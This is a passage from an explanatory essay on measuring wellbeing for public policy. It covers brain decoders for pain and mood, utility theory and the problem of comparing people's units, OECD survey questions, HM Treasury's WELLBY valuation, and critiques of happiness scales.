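Even for physical pain, the score depends on which sign of pain researchers trained the decoder to match. People's ratings and facial expressions are both reasonable signs, but a decoder for one apparently doesn't measure the other. *A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain* tested earlier pain decoders and found that none could predict how much pain people's faces showed. A new decoder trained on facial expressions could, and it had little or no overlap with the earlier ones.

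Wager and colleagues did not claim to have measured the pain of illness, which may differ from the pain of a few seconds of heat. López-Solà, Pujol and colleagues later found that the signature responded to an anti-inflammatory drug in people with knee arthritis (*The neurologic pain signature responds to nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory treatment vs placebo*, 2022). This suggests that the signature can be useful outside the laboratory.

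### From pain to mood

Moods are harder to decode because researchers cannot switch them on and off. They can instead train a decoder on emotions they provoke, then test whether it still works when they leave people alone. *Decoding Spontaneous Emotional States in the Human Brain* (Kragel, Knodt and colleagues, 2016) tested fMRI decoders for distinct emotions this way. When people lay at rest, the decoders' output predicted the feelings they reported at the time and varied with their mood and personality. This is better evidence than another test with the original kind of stimulus, because the decoders could not have been detecting the stimulus instead of the feeling.

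Researchers can also follow the same person for a long time. In *Tracking mood fluctuations with functional network patterns* (2018), Mirchi, Betzel and colleagues used a year of scans of one man and found that patterns of connection between his brain regions tracked his daily mood. With only one participant, the study can't show whether the same patterns would track anyone else's mood.

Electrodes inside the brain give a more direct signal than fMRI, but few people have them. *Mood variations decoded from multi-site intracranial human brain activity* (Sani and colleagues, 2018) studied epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate their seizures. Finding seven suitable volunteers took more than three years. Each volunteer filled in a mood questionnaire on a tablet about a dozen times over several days.

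A dozen mood reports are far too few to set a separate weight for every electrode, so the team selected a small set of informative regions, compressed their signals into a few numbers describing the overall state of the brain, and related only those numbers to mood. To test a decoder, the researchers left out one of the patient's mood reports, trained the decoder on the rest and predicted the missing one. They repeated this for every report. They could predict mood in all seven patients, mostly from limbic regions, which earlier research had linked to emotion.

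Each patient had their own decoder, so the study does not show that a decoder trained on one person would work on another. Testing a decoder on one left-out report at a time may also be too easy. A patient's mood at three o'clock is probably close to her mood at one o'clock, and her brain signals may drift over the same days as she recovers from surgery. A decoder could do fairly well by following the drift. Training on the first days' reports and predicting the last days' reports would be more convincing, though a dozen reports would leave very little to train on.

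Some researchers train decoders on what people see instead of what they report. *Invasive neurophysiology and whole brain connectomics for neural decoding* describes recordings from eight patients with severe depression as they looked at pleasant, neutral and unpleasant pictures for one second each. Including unpleasant pictures helps separate pleasure from arousal. But the category of a picture is a poor substitute for a feeling, especially in depressed people, who may recognise that a picture of a puppy is pleasant but feel nothing.

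### A signal of recovery from depression

The most impressive mood signal so far comes from people receiving deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes deliver regular electrical pulses to a small part of the brain. *Cingulate dynamics track depression recovery with deep brain stimulation* (Alagapan, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reports on ten people who received it for depression that had not responded to other treatments. Their devices could also record brain activity. After 24 weeks, nine of them had improved by more than half on a standard depression scale, which an independent rater fills in after an interview.

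The researchers had usable recordings from six patients. Five recovered in a typical way, so the team labelled their first four weeks "sick" and their last four "stable response". A decoder trained on four of these patients and tested on the fifth achieved an average AUROC of 0.87, meaning it would score a randomly chosen sick recording higher than a randomly chosen recovered one 87 per cent of the time. Unlike Sani's team, these researchers found a pattern that carried over from one patient to another.

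All five patients went from sick to well over the same six months, so a signal that only measured how long the stimulator had been running could have produced the same result. The sixth patient is more informative, having started the 24 weeks with few symptoms but relapsed after about four months in remission. The signal, which the team had derived without this patient's data, matched the rating scale in 75 per cent of weeks and indicated the relapse about five weeks before the scale did. A signal that only measured elapsed time would not have done that, but one patient is limited evidence.

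Besides depression ratings, the researchers compared the signal with patients' facial movements. They filmed the weekly interviews and trained a separate program for each patient to distinguish sick from recovered weeks by these movements. The five typical patients recovered in nearly the same order by either measure.

When psychiatrists raised the voltage, the signal moved towards recovery within a week, but the depression ratings did not change consistently. Perhaps the brain improves before the patient notices, as the early warning of relapse would suggest. Or perhaps stimulation affects the signal directly, and the signal could look healthy even when the patient feels no better. Eight such voltage changes are too few to decide between these explanations.

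Even if the signal perfectly separates severe depression from recovery, nobody has shown that it can distinguish a contented person from a delighted one, which is closer to what a council would need when choosing between a park and a cinema.

### Using a decoder to correct self-reports

According to Health Imaging, Wager and colleagues suggested that brain signatures could help confirm pain when patients cannot communicate it or when "self-reports are otherwise suspect". It makes sense to use them for patients who cannot communicate. Duff, Moultrie and colleagues (2020) set out to apply adult pain signatures to newborn babies, who cannot rate anything, in *Inferring pain experience in infants using quantitative whole-brain functional MRI signatures*. Using signatures to check suspect self-reports seems circular, because researchers train decoders to match self-reports and count them as accurate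 when they do. If Ann rates her mood at 40 and the decoder gives 60, the decoder is wrong by that standard.

The objection is right about errors that everyone shares. If all the volunteers add 10 points to their ratings to please the researchers, the computer will fit the decoder's weights to the inflated ratings, and the decoder's estimates will include the extra 10 points. Collecting more data of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

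Random errors are different. If Ann's finger slips on the slider, nothing in her brain activity beforehand predicts the slip, so over thousands of ratings such errors mostly cancel out. A decoder can therefore be more accurate than the individual ratings that trained it. Combining the two can also help. If a rating and a decoder are each typically wrong by 10 points, their average is typically wrong by

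10 × √((1 + ρ) / 2),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With unrelated errors, that is about 7 points. With a correlation of 0.8, it is 9.5, and the decoder has added almost nothing.

A third measure, such as facial expression, makes it possible to estimate how good each one is without a perfect measure to compare them with. If the errors are unrelated, the correlation between any two measures is the product of their correlations with the true feeling. Suppose reports correlate with the decoder at 0.48 and with facial expressions at 0.40, and the decoder correlates with facial expressions at 0.30. Then the correlation between reports and the true feeling is

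√(0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30) = 0.8.

The same calculation gives 0.6 for the decoder and 0.5 for the face. Reports are the best of the three measures here, but they are not perfect. The calculation does not require them to be. It does require the measures' errors to be unrelated, which is doubtful when the decoder was trained on reports. If shared errors raised the first correlation to 0.60, the estimate for reports would rise to 0.89 even though the reports were no more accurate.

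Alagapan and colleagues found such a disagreement in one patient, whose brain signal showed recovery well before the depression scale did. The patient's individual answers showed more anxiety but no change in the core symptoms of depression, and the psychiatrist's notes confirmed this. The team questioned the scale's total because of the signal, and concluded from the answers and notes that it was misleading. So a decoder can help correct a rating, as long as researchers also have other evidence.

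The philosophers Anna Alexandrova and Daniel Haybron accept that researchers can reasonably weigh many kinds of evidence against each other. But they object that wellbeing researchers usually check whether measures correlate as expected and avoid asking what wellbeing is. The three-measure calculation has the same limitation. It estimates how well each measure tracks whatever the three have in common, which might be pleasure, arousal or a habit of appearing cheerful. Dora, whose partner is secretly unfaithful, would report that she was happy, and her brain activity and smile would match her report, but the three measures would not show whether the affair makes her life go worse.

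## Making brain signals comparable and additive

Suppose researchers found a brain signal that rose whenever a person felt better and fell whenever they felt worse. A council still could not choose a plan by adding up its residents' signals. The signal would rank each person's moments from worst to best, but it might not show how much better one moment is than another, or how one person's gain compares with someone else's.

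### What adding up requires

Scales differ in how far someone can change the numbers without losing information.

| Scale | Changes that lose nothing | Example | What the numbers show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Places in a race | Which hour was better |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive number or adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius | How the size of one gain compares with another |
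| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive number | Length | How many times better one hour was than another |

Besides an interval scale for each person, the council needs to know how people's units compare. If ΔUᵢ is the change in person i's wellbeing on their own scale, the total change is

ΔW = a₁ΔU₁ + a₂ΔU₂ + … + aₙΔUₙ,

where each a converts one person's units into shared ones. The zero points cancel out if every plan affects the same people for the same length of time, but the conversion factors do not. Skyrms and Narens (2019), in *Measuring the hedonimeter*, give an example in which Peter scores two plans 5 and 4, while Paul scores them 2 and 3. The totals are equal, at 7 each. If Peter multiplies his scores by 100, they describe his feelings just as well as before, but the first plan now wins by 502 to 403.

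### The same readings under two rules

Suppose one policy would raise Ann's signal from 40 to 60, another would raise Ben's from 10 to 20, and the council can afford only one of them. If feeling is proportional to the signal, Ann gains 20 units and Ben gains 10. But feeling might instead follow the logarithm of the signal, so that every doubling adds the same amount. The gains are then

Ann: ln 60 − ln 40 = 0.41,

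Ben: ln 20 − ln 10 = 0.69,

and the council should choose Ben's policy.

Feeling could also grow as some power of the brain signal. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, note that the reported strength of a sensation often grows as a power of its physical cause, with a different exponent for different senses. Under such a rule, Ann would gain more than Ben if the exponent were above about 0.43, and less if it were below.

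The council cannot tell from the recordings which rule is right, because under all of them a higher signal means a better feeling. Ann and Ben could rate their feelings, but the council would then need to know how much a rating rises as a feeling improves.

### Counting noticeable steps

Edgeworth's unit, the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice, would avoid this problem. If Ann could notice four such increases as her signal rose from 40 to 60, and Ben could notice six as his rose from 10 to 20, Ben would gain more, whatever formula connects the signal to feeling.

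The economist Yew-Kwang Ng revived this approach in the 1970s and argued that everyone's steps should count equally. Roughly, he assumed that a change is an improvement if at least half of the people prefer it and nobody prefers things as they were. Suppose half of a town gains one noticeable step and the other half loses slightly less than one. The losers notice no difference, so the change is an improvement. This also holds if the halves swap places, so a step must count about the same whoever gains or loses it.

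Someone could reject Ng's starting point, since a loss too small to notice may still be a loss, and enough such losses in a row would leave a person noticeably worse off. The number of steps may also depend on how finely people can tell their feelings apart. A trained wine taster might distinguish 20 degrees of pleasure where a beginner distinguishes five, without enjoying the best wine four times as much.

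### Adding up moments

Kahneman, who won fame for his work on errors of judgement, used the name "objective happiness" for a total built from ratings of separate moments. He and his colleagues worked out what has to be true for the area under Edgeworth's curve to be the right total. They start from instant utility, which is how good or bad a moment feels, as the person reports it at the time or as a physiological measure indicates it. Readings must put moments in order and identify the neutral point between pleasant and unpleasant. The total must then meet three conditions:

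- Adding a neutral stretch to an episode leaves its total unchanged.
- Making a moment feel better never lowers the total.
- Replacing part of an episode with something that has a higher total improves the whole, whatever comes before or after.

Kahneman and colleagues prove that these conditions hold exactly when the total ranks episodes by

∫ v(u(t)) dt,

where u(t) is instant utility at time t, and v is a function that never falls as u rises and is 0 at the neutral point.

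A brain recording doesn't provide the function v. The readings rank the moments, and v turns that ranking into amounts that can be added. To find v, someone has to compare whole episodes, for instance by judging whether one minute of pain at level 8 is as bad as two minutes at level 4. Researchers don't need v if equal gaps between readings already represent equal differences in feeling, but the council doesn't know whether they do for Ann and Ben.

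People enjoy an afternoon walk less if they have played tennis all morning, but Kahneman and colleagues argue that this doesn't violate the third condition, because the tiredness affects how the walk feels and is therefore already in the readings. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, still sees philosophical problems with this condition and with time neutrality, the assumption that a moment counts the same whenever it occurs. Together, the two assumptions imply that a life that starts in misery and ends in joy is exactly as good as the same life in reverse. A strict hedonist can accept that, but many people would prefer the life that improves.

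People's ratings of an episode afterwards can differ greatly from the sum of its moments, although they would be simpler to collect than ratings of each moment. In a study by Redelmeier and Kahneman, patients at a Toronto hospital rated their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The procedures took 23 minutes on average and varied widely in length, but length barely correlated (0.03) with how bad patients later said the whole procedure had been. The average of their ratings at the worst moment and in the final moments correlated much more strongly with their later answers (0.67).

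If memory works this way, extra pain can make a patient remember a procedure as less bad. Suppose a patient's pain ratings over three minutes are 4, 8 and 7. They add up to 19, and the average of the worst and the last is 7.5. A fourth minute at 3 raises the sum to 22 but lowers that average to 5.5. Redelmeier and Kahneman tested this on 682 patients. For a randomly chosen half, the instrument stayed in place for about an extra minute, without the patients being told. The extra minute was uncomfortable, though for many patients it was less painful than the minutes before it. The half given the extra minute rated the procedure better overall.

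People also base choices on such memories. In another experiment, 32 volunteers held a hand in water at 14°C for a minute. In a separate trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C. When they had to repeat one of the trials, 69 per cent chose the longer one. But when Kahneman's team showed people descriptions of a long and a short trial side by side, they almost always chose the short one. People seem to agree that less pain is better, but to lose track of duration when they rely on memory.

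Mitrouchev thinks there is little evidence of a significant gap between what people choose and what they experience, so economists may have reason to go back to choices. The cold-water experiment does show such a gap. But as Kahneman and colleagues acknowledge, these experiments used short episodes in which people were passive, and none mixed pleasant and unpleasant moments. A family deciding where to live might choose better. The experiments also leave v unknown, because a minute-by-minute record can correct someone's memory of how long the pain lasted without showing how much worse an 8 is than a 4.

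### Using time as the yardstick

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern used gambles to put numbers on preferences. The philosophy thesis *Utility Comparisons Naturalized* (Vlaovic, 2006) gives the example of someone who likes coffee best, then tea, then lemonade. He is indifferent between tea for certain and a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of coffee and a 10 per cent chance of lemonade. If lemonade scores 0 and coffee scores 1, tea must score 0.9. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, so this is an interval scale.

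Skyrms and Narens, developing Kahneman's approach, use shares of time instead of chances. Suppose Ann finds an hour of reading exactly as good overall as 20 minutes of dancing plus 40 minutes of waiting for a bus. Reading is a third of the way up from waiting to dancing. Using time also gives the scale a zero point, because an episode that lasts no time has no value. A feeling is at zero if prolonging it makes the episode neither better nor worse. This zero point makes the scale a ratio scale, so if waiting is neutral for Ann, dancing is three times as pleasant as reading, minute for minute.

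In principle, this could settle which rule connects Ann's own signal to her feelings. If feeling is proportional to the signal, a minute at 60 is as good for her as a minute and a half at 40. If feeling is proportional to the logarithm of the signal, with a signal of 1 as neutral, a minute at 60 is as good as about 1.1 minutes at 40.

Ann would have to make these judgements herself, and the theorem applies only if she can compare any two episodes and her judgements vary smoothly. Enough time at a faint pleasure must also outweigh any intense but short one, which is why the oyster's life can rank above the human one. Skyrms and Narens concede that assumptions of this kind are psychologically questionable. The colonoscopy results also suggest a practical problem, because the method measures pleasure by duration, which people often ignore when they look back.

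Even if the method works, Ann's and Ben's units remain arbitrary. Skyrms and Narens therefore reject adding people's scores and multiply them instead. For Peter and Paul, the products are 5 × 2 = 10 for the first plan and 4 × 3 = 12 for the second. If Peter multiplies his scores by 100, the products become 1,000 and 1,200, so the second plan still wins. If feeling is proportional to the signal, the product for Ann's policy is 60 × 10 = 600, and the product for Ben's is 40 × 20 = 800. Ben's policy wins because it doubles his signal, while Ann's policy raises hers by only half. Comparing proportional gains avoids the problem of units, but treating a doubling for Ben as better than a 50 per cent rise for Ann is a moral choice.

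Multiplication also fails in cases a council would face every day. Skyrms and Narens found no sensible way to combine scores when some people are in net pleasure and others in net pain, so a single resident with severe toothache could make the calculation impossible. The method also cannot compare plans that affect different numbers of people. Adding a resident with a score of 2 doubles the product and adding one with a score of 0.5 halves it, but the same resident could have either score, depending on an arbitrary choice of unit.

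Uncertainty causes another problem. Suppose a plan has an equal chance of giving Adam 1 and Eve 5, or Adam 5 and Eve 1. The product is 5 in both cases, so the plan is worth 5 if the council multiplies before averaging. If it averages first, Adam and Eve each expect 3, and the plan is worth 3 × 3, or 9. The council would have to choose between the two methods, which can rank plans differently.

### Looking for a scale already in the brain

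Many researchers in neuroeconomics, which combines economics, psychology and brain science to explain choices, think the brain already contains a scale, so researchers would not need to construct one. *The utility of goods or actions?* (Petracca, 2022) describes their best evidence, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad's recordings of single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. Monkeys chose between different amounts of different juices. Some neurons tracked the value of a juice on offer, and others tracked the value of the juice the monkey chose, whatever its type. The signals did not depend on where the juice was or how the monkey had to move to get it, and the value of one juice did not change when the alternatives did.

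According to Petracca, these recordings are consistent with the common measure of desirability that economists have wanted since Edgeworth. The measure would be cardinal, meaning that it would show both the order of options and the size of the gaps between them. Damage to this part of the brain also severely disrupts choice, which suggests that the signals help produce choices. *Neural Random Utility* (2019) assesses whether a cardinal model can relate brain measurements to choices that vary from one occasion to the next.

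The same neurons also adapt to the range of values on offer, which makes their signals hard to add up as a measure of welfare. Suppose a neuron's firing rate always spans 5 to 25 pulses a second. In a session where the monkey can get between 0 and 2 drops of juice, each drop adds 10 pulses a second. In a session where it can get between 0 and 10 drops, each adds only 2. A researcher who added up pulses from both sessions would be mixing two different units, even though the pulses came from the same brain.

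In human scans, the value signal appears in a neighbouring region that belongs to a different brain network, so it is unclear how well the monkey results apply to people. The orbitofrontal cortex also seems unnecessary for some choices, such as habitual ones. The neurons track how much an animal wants something while it is choosing, which may differ from how much it enjoys it afterwards.

*Neurobiological measurements of cardinal utility* (Zizzo, 2002) rejects three other candidates for a scale in the brain. One was electrical stimulation of the brain, which rats will press a lever to receive. The strength of the current gives an exact physical unit, but lever pressing shows wanting rather than liking. Another was the difference in activity between the brain's two halves, which later studies found to be a poor guide to emotional traits and depression.

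The third candidate was dopamine, which Zizzo thought either marks events that deserve attention or helps the brain learn. If it carries the reward prediction error, simple arithmetic shows why adding it up would not give total pleasure. Each error is the reward at that moment plus the change in V, the reward the person still expects, so when the errors over a whole episode go into a sum, the values of V in the middle cancel out. If the person expects nothing more at the end, this leaves

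total of the errors = total reward received − reward expected at the start.

A wonderful holiday worth 100 to someone who expected 100 would produce a prediction error of 0, while a dull weekend worth 30 to someone who expected 10 would produce an error of 20. The errors would therefore rank the weekend above the holiday, even if they were recorded perfectly and on a perfect scale.

Fumagalli (2013), in *The Futile Search for True Utility*, objects to the search for a single quantity in the brain that economists could treat as true utility. He distinguishes notions of utility that people in the debate often confuse. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in someone's choices, experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels, and neural utility is what some neuroeconomists think the brain computes.

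Kahneman and colleagues imagine a patient whose choices don't reflect the pain he experiences. He has severe amnesia and owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he doesn't mind which toaster he uses. A brain signal that predicted his choices would be the same for both toasters and so wouldn't reflect the pain, while a signal that tracked the pain wouldn't help predict his choices. Since neither signal is his "true" utility, a researcher who wanted to measure his welfare would have to decide which notion of utility matters before measuring his brain signals.

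Neuroeconomists can accept this and still defend their field. In his earlier thesis, *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroeconomics*, Fumagalli (2011) agrees that they can help economists build models that predict and explain choices better. In *On the Potential of Neuroeconomics*, Bernheim (2008) also sees some promise, but points out that economists often assume only that people act as if they maximise utility, not that their brains assign a utility to each option. A brain signal could therefore help a shop forecast sales without measuring its customers' wellbeing.

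### Comparing one brain with another

Even a perfect scale within each brain would not show how Ann's units compare with Ben's. The English economist Stanley Jevons, whom Vlaovic quotes, wrote in 1871 that one mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another. He thought nobody could discover the difference if it applied equally to everything the person felt. If all of Ben's pleasures and pains were a thousand times stronger, he would make the same choices, because their relative strengths would not change.

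Even when researchers measure Ann's and Ben's brain signals in the same physical units, the signals may not be comparable. The same amount of dopamine may have less effect in an older brain, which has fewer receptors. A thick skull can lower an EEG reading by weakening the voltages that reach the electrode. Researchers often report fMRI signals as a percentage change from a resting baseline, so two people with the same absolute rise can get different scores if their baselines differ.

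Researchers often deal with such differences by normalising, which means rescaling each person's signal by that person's own range. Suppose Ann's signal ordinarily varies from 20 to 100 and Ben's from 5 to 25. On a scale from 0 to 1, Ann's policy raises her signal from 0.25 to 0.5, and Ben's raises his from 0.25 to 0.75. Ben now gains twice as much as Ann, whereas in the raw readings she gained twice as much as he did.

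The rescaled scores are right only if Ann's and Ben's best moments feel equally good and their worst moments feel equally bad. Ben's readings could be weak because his skull is thick or because his feelings are faint, and the readings could be identical in both cases. Rescaling corrects the readings in the first case but exaggerates his feelings in the second. Researchers who normalise the readings therefore assume that Ann's and Ben's feelings span the same range, which is what they wanted to find out.

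Rescaling can also hide changes within one person. If an antidepressant makes all of a patient's feelings a third as strong, and researchers normalise her brain signal separately for the periods before and during treatment, her scores will cover the same range in both.

Vlaovic argues that comparisons between people can still be true. He adopts the philosopher Timothy Schroeder's theory that desires consist in the way the brain's reward system drives learning. If so, there could be a physical fact about whether Ann's desire is stronger than Ben's. Vlaovic is mainly concerned with whether such facts exist and says little about how to discover them, which is what the council needs to know. His theory is also limited to comparing the strength of desires, not pleasures.

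*The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* argues that no instrument, even one like a thermometer, could let us compare people's utility, because the difficulty is that they are different subjects, not that we cannot see into other minds. This is persuasive if utility is only a ranking of what each person prefers, because two rankings have no common unit. It is less persuasive if pleasure is a felt intensity, because a hedonist can then say that Ann's pleasure either is or is not stronger than Ben's, and that the difficulty is finding out.

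### How far shared biology helps

A natural reply to Jevons is that human beings are built alike. People rely on this all the time, for example when a nurse treats a child with a broken arm before one with a grazed knee. Kahneman and colleagues offer some evidence from the colonoscopy research. For 53 patients, an observer estimated the discomfort every minute instead of asking them. The average of the observer's highest and final estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' own later judgements. Kahneman and colleagues also think the neutral point, at which an experience is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, feels the same to everyone and can help match people's scales.

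These results are good evidence that people show and describe pain in similar ways. They do not rule out hidden differences in how much pain people feel, because the correlation would not change if some patients felt twice as much pain but looked and spoke the same. A thousandfold difference between two people with similar nerves, brains and reactions would be very hard to explain, but moderate differences remain possible.

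Suppose the feeling a person gets from each unit of signal can be anywhere from half to twice the average. One of Ann's units could then produce between a quarter and four times as much feeling as one of Ben's. If feeling is proportional to the signal, a gain of 100 for Ann would add more feeling than a gain of 10 for Ben even in the worst case, but her actual gain of 20 might not. We also can't use shared biology to choose between the proportional rule and the logarithm, since Ann and Ben could share either.

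Measuring more people can help when the same brain signal goes with stronger feelings in some people than in others. Among thousands of residents, those who feel more than average per unit of signal will roughly balance those who feel less, provided both groups are equally common among likely users of the park and of the cinema. But if older residents prefer the park, younger ones prefer the cinema, and the same reading goes with a weaker feeling at 70 than at 30, the total will favour the park too much, no matter how many residents the council measures.

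## Choosing a measure for public policy

Governments that take wellbeing into account usually ask people about their lives instead of measuring their brains. According to the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), by 2023 close to 90 per cent of countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, collected data on life satisfaction in national household surveys. A council considering a brain measure therefore needs to know whether the measure would improve on these surveys, or at least add something they miss.

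### The questions in official surveys

The OECD first issued guidelines for such surveys in 2013 and revised them in 2025. Its *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) recommends three core questions, each answered from 0 to 10. People rate how satisfied they are with life as a whole these days, how worthwhile they feel the things they do are, and how much pain they have felt over the past week. The three questions take about a minute. If a survey has room for only one, it should be the one on life satisfaction. The pain question covers emotional as well as physical pain, so it should pick up grief, which the brain signature for physical pain misses.

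Surveys can also ask how happy, worried, calm or sad people felt yesterday. Yesterday may have been an unusual day for any one person, so the OECD advises against these questions in surveys of fewer than 2,000 people and prefers at least 5,000. A small park may have too few neighbours for a survey of that size.

Since 2011, Britain's Office for National Statistics has asked people how satisfied they are with their lives, how worthwhile they find the things they do, and how happy and anxious they felt the day before. A hedonist would look mainly at the answers about happiness and anxiety, and a life-satisfaction theorist at the answer about life satisfaction. The OECD treats all such answers as one component of wellbeing, alongside income, health, safety and social connections, and doesn't commit itself to either theory.

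### The price of a point of life satisfaction

HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) explains how British officials can include life satisfaction in a cost-benefit analysis. Its unit is the wellbeing-adjusted life year (WELLBY), a one-point change in life satisfaction on a 0–10 scale for one person for one year. The Treasury values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000.

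Suppose a new park raises the life satisfaction of 10,000 people by 0.2 points for a year. The benefit is

10,000 × 0.2 × 1 = 2,000 WELLBYs,

2,000 × £13,000 = £26 million.

The Treasury's range gives £20 million to £32 million. If the park cost £22 million, it would be worth building at the central value but not at the low one.

The Treasury uses the same price for rich and poor people and defends this as fair. The sum also treats 0.2 points for 10,000 people as equal to 2 points for 1,000, and a rise from 3 to 4 as equal to a rise from 7 to 8. The Treasury acknowledges that studies of this kind assume the steps on the scale are equal in size and mean the same for everybody. Adding up brain scores would require the same assumptions.

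The low value comes from health policy, where the Treasury already valued a year of life in full health at £70,158 in 2019 prices. The Treasury assumes that a person with no health problems scores about 8 for life satisfaction, and that a life scoring 1 is no better than death. A healthy year is then worth 7 points, and one point is worth £70,158 / 7 = £10,023. A small British study estimated that life is no better than death at a score nearer to 2, which would raise the value of a point to £70,158 / 6 = £11,693.

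The high value comes from the relationship between income and life satisfaction. The Treasury uses an estimate that life satisfaction rises by 1.96 times the rise in the natural logarithm of income. For a small change, an extra pound therefore adds 1.96 / M points to the life satisfaction of someone with income M. At average earnings of £30,673, one point is worth

£30,673 / 1.96 = £15,649.

Even this figure depends on how researchers convert one scale into another. The original study used a scale from 1 to 7 and found a coefficient of 1.25, which the Treasury multiplied by 11/7, the ratio of possible answers on the two scales. Matching the ends of the scales instead would mean multiplying by 10/6, the ratio of gaps between answers, and would give a value of about £14,700.

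Life satisfaction suits some of the council's options better than others. The Treasury's guidance recommends it for lasting changes and frequent activities, but warns that a single trip to the cinema may make someone happy for an evening without affecting how they rate their life. Questions about mood would better capture the cinema's effect, but the Treasury has no standard monetary value for a change in mood. The council could therefore have a value in pounds for the park but none for the cinema, even if people enjoyed both.

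Other methods can also give different prices. A study for a water company used WELLBYs to put the loss from sewage flooding at £145,220 per home. Asking people what they would pay to reduce the risk gave £101,500. The Treasury suggests that the gap may arise because the first method used real floods and the second used hypothetical ones.

HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, the government's main manual for judging spending proposals, keeps the WELLBY and refers officials to the wellbeing guidance for its value. When an MP asked in June 2026 whether the Treasury would update that guidance, the Chancellor cited the 2021 version and did not announce a new one, according to Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026). Officials still have to adjust the £13,000 value for inflation and economic growth since 2019.

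### The case against survey answers

Many surveys offer only a few answers, such as "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy". Timothy Bond, an economist, told Purdue University (2019) that people who choose the same answer may feel it more or less strongly. Bond and Lang (2019) argue in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* that researchers who don't know these differences usually can't tell which of two groups is happier on average.

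Suppose researchers fit a bell curve to the answers from each of two towns. Easton has an average happiness of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, while Weston has an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.2. Easton seems happier. But the answers show only the order of people's feelings, so they fit equally well with a scale on which every score x becomes eˣ. If μ is the old average and σ is the standard deviation, the new average is e^(μ + σ²/2):

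Easton: e^(1.0 + 0.50) = 4.48,

Weston: e^(0.8 + 0.72) = 4.57.

Weston now ranks as happier, although nobody has changed their answer. If the town with the higher average also had the wider spread, a scale that widened the gaps between low levels of happiness instead of high ones could reverse the ranking. With this standard method, the ranking holds on every scale only if the two spreads are exactly equal.

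An empirical companion paper, also called *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, re-examines nine well-known findings, including the dip in happiness in middle age and the effects of marriage and disability. None of them followed from the order of the answers alone. In Medical Xpress (2019), Kevin Lang recommends that governments look at suicide, longevity, illness and environmental damage instead. These outcomes matter, but a new park might make thousands of people slightly happier without detectably changing any of them.

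People can also change how they use a scale. Ann might rate her life 7, then make friends whose lives are better than she had thought possible and begin to reserve 10 for lives like theirs. If her own life improves over the same year, she may still rate it 7, and a survey would show no improvement. One of the OECD's optional questions asks how satisfied people were a year ago. If Ann now gives last year a 5, which she rated 7 at the time, she may have changed her scale, or she may have forgotten how she felt.

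Adaptation to hardship is more troubling. Suppose a man loses the use of his legs and rates his life 4, and three years later he rates it 7. He may really feel better, he may have changed what he means by 7, or he may have learned to expect less. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people in lasting deprivation can become content with very little, so a government that relied on their satisfaction would overlook what they lack.

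A brain measure might help to show whether the man feels better or is just using the rating scale differently, if researchers could check the measure against something other than his own ratings. It would not answer Sen's objection, because Sen would expect the man's brain to show contentment. People also don't always adapt. The Treasury's guidance reports that unemployment lowers life satisfaction in Britain by about 0.46 points, on top of the effect of lost wages, and that people's ratings stay low for as long as they are out of work.

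### Evidence that the answers mean something

People's survey ratings of their feelings predict what they later do, which suggests the ratings are not arbitrary. In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald (2022) used surveys that followed tens of thousands of people in three countries. Those who gave lower ratings were more likely to later leave their job, partner or neighbourhood, and to go to hospital. A single rating predicted these events better than a set of economic and social facts about the person.

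The relationship between ratings and later actions was also close to a straight line. This gives some support to the Treasury's assumption of equal steps. If the step from 3 to 4 were much larger than the step from 7 to 8, it would probably have a larger effect on whether people quit their jobs. Bond and Lang could reply that we don't know whether quitting increases in proportion to unhappiness. The relationship between ratings and quitting can be a straight line even if both have curved relationships with feelings.

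*Objective Confirmation of Subjective Measures of Human Well-Being* (Oswald and Stephen Wu, 2010) compared life satisfaction ratings with living conditions across US states. The ratings came from a survey of 1.3 million people and were averaged by state, after adjusting for differences between the residents. Economists had already ranked the states for quality of life using facts such as sunshine, crime and commuting times, without asking anyone how they felt. The two sets of results correlated at 0.6. Differences in how individuals use the rating scale largely cancel out in such big samples, so this is better evidence for comparing states than for comparing two people.

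Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer (2023) have since tested scale use more directly in *Happy Times*, by measuring how long people took to answer a happiness question. Someone whose happiness is near the border between "pretty happy" and "very happy" should hesitate, while someone far above it should answer quickly. Response times can thus reveal some of the differences in happiness between people who give the same answer. Liu and Netzer found that the usual statistical assumptions failed in some cases, but that the conclusions researchers had drawn from them were mostly in the right direction.

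In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Daniel Benjamin and colleagues (2023) asked people to rate things that should get the same score from everyone, such as features of a simple picture. People used the scales differently, in ways related to characteristics such as age. Correcting for these differences changed some findings about wellbeing but not others. A council could add a few such questions to its survey at little cost. The answers would show whether Ann generally gives generous ratings, but not whether her joy is as intense as Ben's.

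### Blood pressure and cortisol

Economists have mostly used biological data to check survey answers, not to replace them. The serotonin-transporter gene studies were one attempt at this, and David Blanchflower and Oswald (2008) made another in *Hypertension and Happiness across Nations*. Doctors had linked high blood pressure to poor mental health, so they reasoned that high blood pressure should be less common in happier countries. Among the 16 European countries they compared, people in the happier ones did report fewer blood pressure problems.

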